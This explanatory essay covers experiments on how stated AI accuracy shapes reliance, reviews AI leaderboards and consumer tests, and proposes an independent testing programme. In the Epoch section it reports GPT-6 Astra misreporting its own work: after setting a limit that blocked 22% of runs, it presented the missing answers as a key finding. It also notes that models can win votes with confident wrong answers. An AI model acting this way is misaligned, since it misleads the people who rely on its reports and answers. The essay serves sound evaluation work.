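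These students could see at a glance which displays were hard. Without such a cue, people may follow a tool too rarely even when it is much better than they are. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with an analogy, such as "about as accurate as the five day weather forecast".

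The stated accuracy had no detectable effect on how often people followed the system. The system was right on seven of the ten applications. Participants got 54% right without the figure and 55% with it, so they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. People may have overrated their own skill, as He and colleagues suspect, but the study did not measure this. That explanation would fit Yin's finding that reliance rose once people saw their own score beside the model's. It would also fit the result of a small pilot of the loan task, in which people got only 43% right without help.

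Another possible explanation is that 75% was close to what participants had already assumed. In Yin's first experiment, a stated accuracy of 70% also had about the same effect as no figure. Both explanations could be true. Someone who expects an AI to be right three-quarters of the time, and believes they are just as good, has no reason to change an answer after reading that the system is 75% accurate.

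People who read an analogy for the system's accuracy got 48% of the applications right, significantly fewer than the other two groups. Some participants liked having a familiar comparison, but one wrote, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time", and judged the system accordingly. Another, who read that the system was as reliable as French trains are punctual, had never taken a French train. The analogies tied a measured figure to people's impressions of something else, and those impressions varied. A follow-up with 248 people found that the choice of analogy made no difference to how much people relied on the system. But everyone in it read analogies, so it could not confirm that analogies lower accuracy.

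### When the adviser is worse than its user

The case for disclosing an AI's accuracy is clearest when its advice is bad. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then created three AI advisers by choosing sets of five transcripts on which GPT-4 had been right once, twice or three times.

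Each of the 545 participants worked through one set alone, then saw the AI's guesses and could replace their own. A correct answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned them $3. About half the participants first learned how many of the five the AI had got right.

| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Transcripts on which they switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from their own guesses |
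|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | No real change |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points (could be chance) |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points (could be chance) |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 points |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy followed good and bad advisers about equally often. On average they expected their adviser to be right on three of the five transcripts, whichever one they had. That was a good estimate of GPT-4's accuracy across all the transcripts but far too high for the set on which it was right only once. People who learned that the AI was worse than they expected relied on it less. Those who learned that it was right 60% of the time hardly changed their behaviour, because the figure matched their expectation.

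The benefit of disclosing the 20% figure is less certain than the abstract suggests. The two groups with the worst adviser finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. The group that didn't know the figure fell five points because it had started at about 31%, while the informed group had started at about 25%. That starting gap arose by chance, before anyone saw the AI's guesses. Comparing each group with its own starting point is reasonable because most guesses stayed the same, but the informed group also had fewer right answers to lose. With the 40% adviser, though, informed participants finished significantly more accurate than uninformed ones.

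The disclosure was also far more specific than a published test could be, because it gave the AI's score on the same transcripts the participant saw. A published test would have shown GPT-4's overall score of 56%. People already expected about 60%, so that figure would probably not have protected them from the advice that was right only 20% of the time. A test result can correct a mistaken impression of how well an AI does a task only if the test covers that kind of task.

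People can also be discouraged from using a helpful tool when they don't know how accurate it is. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and others with a lie detector that was right 67% of the time. Participants did not know this figure, and only a minority chose to use the detector. Those who did almost always followed it. Publishing the figure might have persuaded more people to use the detector and warned them that it was wrong a third of the time.

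### From simple predictors to chatbots

None of these experiments gave people an accuracy figure during a conversation with a chatbot. Two used language model output, but participants saw only bare guesses or lists of successes and failures. A chatbot usually explains its answers, and people who judged GPT-3.5's exam answers became more confident when its explanations were longer, whether or not the answers were right. An accuracy figure shown alongside such explanations might therefore influence people less than it influenced Yin's participants, who saw only a yes or a no.

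Chatbot users also get less feedback than Yin's participants, who learned exactly how many of the first 20 predictions were right. Users miss some errors, which makes an assistant seem more accurate than it is, so they should give more weight to a relevant test result than Yin's participants should have. If they discount test results as quickly as those participants did, their own observations will lead them to overestimate the assistant's accuracy.

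A single figure is also less informative for a tool that does many kinds of work. One alternative is a confidence score for each answer. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI more often when its confidence in a prediction was high, as they should if the scores are accurate. They also cite research on loan and bail decisions in which confidence scores did not improve people's accuracy. Even accurate scores may not help someone who can't tell how likely their own answer is to be right.

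Yin and colleagues suggest having people make predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they find out how good they are at the task. A chatbot user could similarly answer a few test questions before asking the chatbot. This would show how well the user does without the tool, which a published test leaves out.

In all these experiments, participants' main alternative to the accuracy figure was their own judgement or experience. None of the experiments tested whether a figure can outweigh a stranger's vivid account of a failure, so they can't show how people would weigh a published test against Reddit posts. Posts may matter most before the first use, when people have no observations of their own, which is also when stated accuracy had its largest effect on Yin's participants.

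Most of the experiments also tested how much people relied on one tool rather than which of two they chose. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Stated accuracy was among the features that influenced them most, along with the amount of training data and the source of the algorithm. Accuracy figures may therefore affect which tool people choose more than how they use it. Yin's participants each read only one figure, and those who read 90% behaved much like those who read 95%, although a tool that is 90% accurate makes twice as many errors. People might notice that difference more easily if they saw the two figures side by side, or saw error rates of 10% and 5%.

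## Comparative tests of AI that already exist, and what they leave out

Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but often don't compare it with its current rivals. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested its new model against the other's, because the rival model didn't exist yet when they ran their tests. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI compared Astra mostly with its predecessor. People choosing between the two need results from someone who has tested both models.

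### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, the best-known independent ranking, is based on visitors' blind votes. Unlike most anecdotes, each vote compares two answers to the same prompt, and a dull result counts as much as a startling one. But visitors choose when to vote. By June 2026, they had cast 82 million votes in 700 million conversations, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

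A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score R. On the scale commonly used for such rankings, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A has 1,450 points and model B has 1,400, voters prefer A's answer in 57% of comparisons and B's in the other 43%. The method finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model that wins 60% of its votes against a 1,300-point opponent would score about 1,370, while one that wins only 45% against a 1,450-point opponent would score about 1,415.

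These scores measure what visitors like, so a wrong answer can win. Someone who asks a question based on a false premise may prefer a confident reply to one that challenges the premise. Arena has published a separate test of whether models challenge nonsensical questions. Across more than 80 models, the share of questions clearly challenged ranged from 2% to 91%.

### Private versions and the Llama 4 episode

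A ranking can also mislead if companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

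Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high through luck alone. By the formula above, 20 extra points raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. Users would barely notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places when the leaders are close together. New votes would gradually correct the error if the company releases the version it tested.

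When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Arena updated its policies in response, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*. Leaderboard readers could not have discovered the substitution from the score.

Large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts went from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may be real for people whose questions resemble those on Arena, but the test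 doesn't measure whether the model improved at anything else.

The site had also silently retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores compare models through shared opponents, so removing models weakens those comparisons. If visitors' prompts change over time, a retired model's score is also based on older prompts than the ones its successors answered.

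Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their model less often than its rivals. They disclose this. Their main proposal is that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and this rule would apply to Cohere too.

Arena, which was called LMArena until January 2026, has since become a large business. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $150 million that month at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that by June its annualized revenue was $100 million, largely from selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. These payments need not affect the rankings. The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues describe began before the paid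 service did, so money can't fully explain it. But the site now has a stronger reason to keep the large companies happy.

### Two models with the same index score

Experts can judge qualities that voters miss, but judging each answer takes much more work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

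Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

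Epoch published results for newer models on November 17. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Yet the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

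An overall score can hide differences between tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the earlier Astra an overall index score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

The benchmarks in an index may also omit qualities that matter at work. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular tests. In October, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart it designed from many examples of Epoch's style.

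The 17-point gap is uncertain too. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance could just barely produce a lead of that size. The tasks also come from one organisation's work, so the results are most useful to people who do similar research.

Another comparison from the same month put the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but described it as bad at software engineering. Both results could be right. They don't settle which model is better overall, but a lawyer and a research assistant have reasons to look at different tests.

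Scores also depend on how testers award credit. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, counts a freelance project as a success only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best result at the time was 15.8%, by Fable 5. Epoch's 65% comes from different tasks and newer models, and it also includes partial credit. A score with partial credit is useful to someone who plans to fix the output, but anyone who wants to hand over the whole job needs the success rate.

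### News and money questions

Broadcasters and consumer organisations have tested the versions of AI assistants that ordinary people use. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists checked four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then extended the test to 22 organisations in 18 countries (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free consumer versions (Search Engine Journal, *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*). According to EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Some 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading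 attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

The British consumer organisation Which? tested six tools in November 2025 with 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and ethical responsibility. In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. The table combines these scores with the EBU's error rates for individual assistants. TechRound lists the 2025 scores, and Charles's *Largest Study Of Its Kind Finds AI Assistants Get The News Wrong* reports the error rates.

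| Tool | News answers with a significant problem, 2025 | Which? score, November 2025 | Which? money score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 64% | 60% |
| Copilot | 37% | 68% | 66% |
| Gemini | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Google AI Overviews | Not tested | 70% | 63% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 55% | Not tested |
| Perplexity | 30% | 71% | 60% |

Gemini did worst on questions about news and best on questions about money. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's news answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. Sourcing matters more to a journalist who needs to trace a claim than to someone who never opens the links.

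The news study was large enough to distinguish between some of the assistants. With about 680 answers each, the one-point gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be chance, but Perplexity's six-point lead over ChatGPT is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The Which? tests were much smaller. If the difference between two tools varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, 15 questions give a margin of error of about 11 points, which is more than the gap between first and last place in the money test.

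Half of Gemini's lead over Perplexity in that test came from ethical responsibility, on which they scored 69% and 47%. The order would have been the same on accuracy alone, with Gemini at 67% and ChatGPT and Perplexity at 58%. Which? asked different questions in each round, so Perplexity's fall from first to joint last doesn't show that it got worse. The BBC's results are easier to compare over time. ASIS International reports that, among answers to BBC questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second.

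Even a small test can find errors worth knowing about. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT described a product that didn't exist. Copilot and Google's overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Fifteen questions are too few to show how often such errors occur, but readers can learn from them to check rates and dates.

Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the ranking. OpenAI said that its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. That is a reason for a report to list the settings it used, but it doesn't show that Which? tested the wrong thing, since many people use a free product with its default settings.

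### What a standing programme would need

Unlike car crash tests, none of these comparisons provides a regular series of results produced under published rules. The broadcasters have proposed a similar arrangement for news. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU and its members consider continuous independent monitoring essential and are looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

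Programmers who use Ruby on Rails, a set of tools for building websites, already have a recurring test that compares AI agents on Rails work. The board of the Rails Foundation, which supports Rails, had heard from many programmers, and knew from its own teams, that AI agents wrote Rails code well. In *Agents on Rails* (2026), the foundation explains that it "needed more than anecdotal evidence" and commissioned the software company Evil Martians to compare the agents. The foundation publishes the tasks and method and plans to repeat the test as promising models appear.

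A broader programme would have to test the products people use. Testers would open ordinary accounts, keep the default settings and avoid identifying themselves, so that a company couldn't give them a better version. They would test free and paid versions separately. As the Llama 4 episode shows, people learn little from the score of a version they can't use.

The programme would also need unpublished tasks. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Mercor, which sells expert work for training and testing AI, extended it with tasks that it kept private. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% on the published tasks to 61.8% on the extended set, while Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3% and overtook it. Mercor's new tasks may be harder, so the drops don't prove that companies trained on the published ones. But the change in order shows that scores on public tasks can be a poor guide to performance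 on new ones.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes or favouritism. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private organisations holding the tasks. Public tests have faults too. Mantell and Stewart report that of the eight benchmarks in Epoch's October reviews, one passed, three were flawed and four lacked enough information for a verdict. A testing programme could let outside experts inspect the tasks in confidence, then publish the tasks after each round. It would need new tasks anyway, because running a question through a company's product gives the company a copy.

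Each task also needs several runs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Fable 5.1 completed 58 of 63 runs in the Rails test, which gave each model three attempts at 21 tasks, and that it passed 20 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on one task, and the other two were on tasks it completed on another attempt. A test with one attempt per task could not have distinguished tasks the model failed every time from tasks it failed only sometimes.

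A large programme would not be especially expensive. Suppose it compares five assistants in ten subjects, using 260 shared questions per subject, enough to distinguish the earlier assistants A and B. An expert who takes ten minutes to check each of the 13,000 answers will need about 2,200 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $220,000 per round, plus the cost of writing the questions. Repeated runs would multiply the cost, but testers could limit them to a sample of the questions.

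Each result would need a date, a product version and a list of settings. Retests should reuse some confidential questions from earlier rounds, so that readers can tell a change in the product from a change in the test. Regular retests would also catch some unannounced changes, which is the purpose of the daily trackers of Claude Code.

Publishing results by task would let people choose the test closest to their own work. The results should include price and speed as well as accuracy. In the Rails test, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both completed 58 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes.

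Independent funding for AI tests is hard to arrange. Taxpayers and insurers, who don't sell cars, pay for American crash tests, but many of the organisations that test AI have some interest in the outcome. Arena earns money from AI companies, and broadcasters compete with AI assistants for people who want news. This competition gives broadcasters a reason to define problems strictly, though it doesn't make their findings wrong. Publishing the grading rules and every result, as Singh and colleagues want Arena to do, would let readers judge how much such interests matter.

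### Would the results be out of date, or too narrow?

AI products can change before a tester finishes writing the report. Kryukov and Petrov published their results for Fable 5.1 one day after its release, which is possible when software can run the tests and check the answers. Human grading takes longer, but Epoch published results for the next versions less than a month after its October report. A fast programme could publish automatic results first and add expert grades later, though it could still miss a fault that lasted only a few days.

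Older results also keep some value when the weakness they found persists. The BBC's second round found fewer problems than the first, but a reader who had learned from the first to check an assistant's news answers would still have been right to check them.

No test programme could cover every task people bring to an assistant, just as crash tests don't reproduce every crash. Testers could start with common tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard for users to notice, such as questions about tax, medicines and legal rights. They would also need to choose typical examples. Epoch AI notes that the makers of one professional benchmark used language models to make tasks harder, and that this may have made them less like ordinary work.

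People would still have to try the products for themselves on matters of taste, such as writing style.

### Would companies train for the test, and users stop checking?

Companies will try to improve scores that affect their sales, as car manufacturers did when they strengthened the side that the crash test covered. This is harmless, or even useful, if doing well on the test requires doing well at the job. A company that wants better scores on unseen tax questions has to make its assistant better at tax. Training for votes is riskier because a model can win them with a wrong answer that is agreeable or confident. New tasks in every round reduce the benefit of memorising old ones, but companies could still neglect subjects that the programme never tests. Varying some of the subjects without notice would discourage this.

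A good score may also lead people to rely on a product too much. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a user checks 70% of the answers and catches every error in those. The user misses 1.5 errors per 100 answers. If a better assistant gets only 2% wrong, but the user sees its high score and checks just 20%, the user misses 1.6. The user does much less checking but misses slightly more errors, which may be acceptable for recipes but not for medicines.

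Many people already trust AI search tools without a published score. In the 2025 Which? survey, reported by The Independent, around half of respondents trusted the tools' answers to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. A poor test result could lower that trust, as it lowered trust in the worst adviser in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment.

Showing errors by subject would probably help users more than a single grade or a star rating. Someone who read "Wrong on 12 of 100 tax questions, mostly because of old rates" would know when to check an answer and what to look for. The experiments on stated accuracy didn't cover such warnings, so a programme that tests AI products would also have to test its labels on users.
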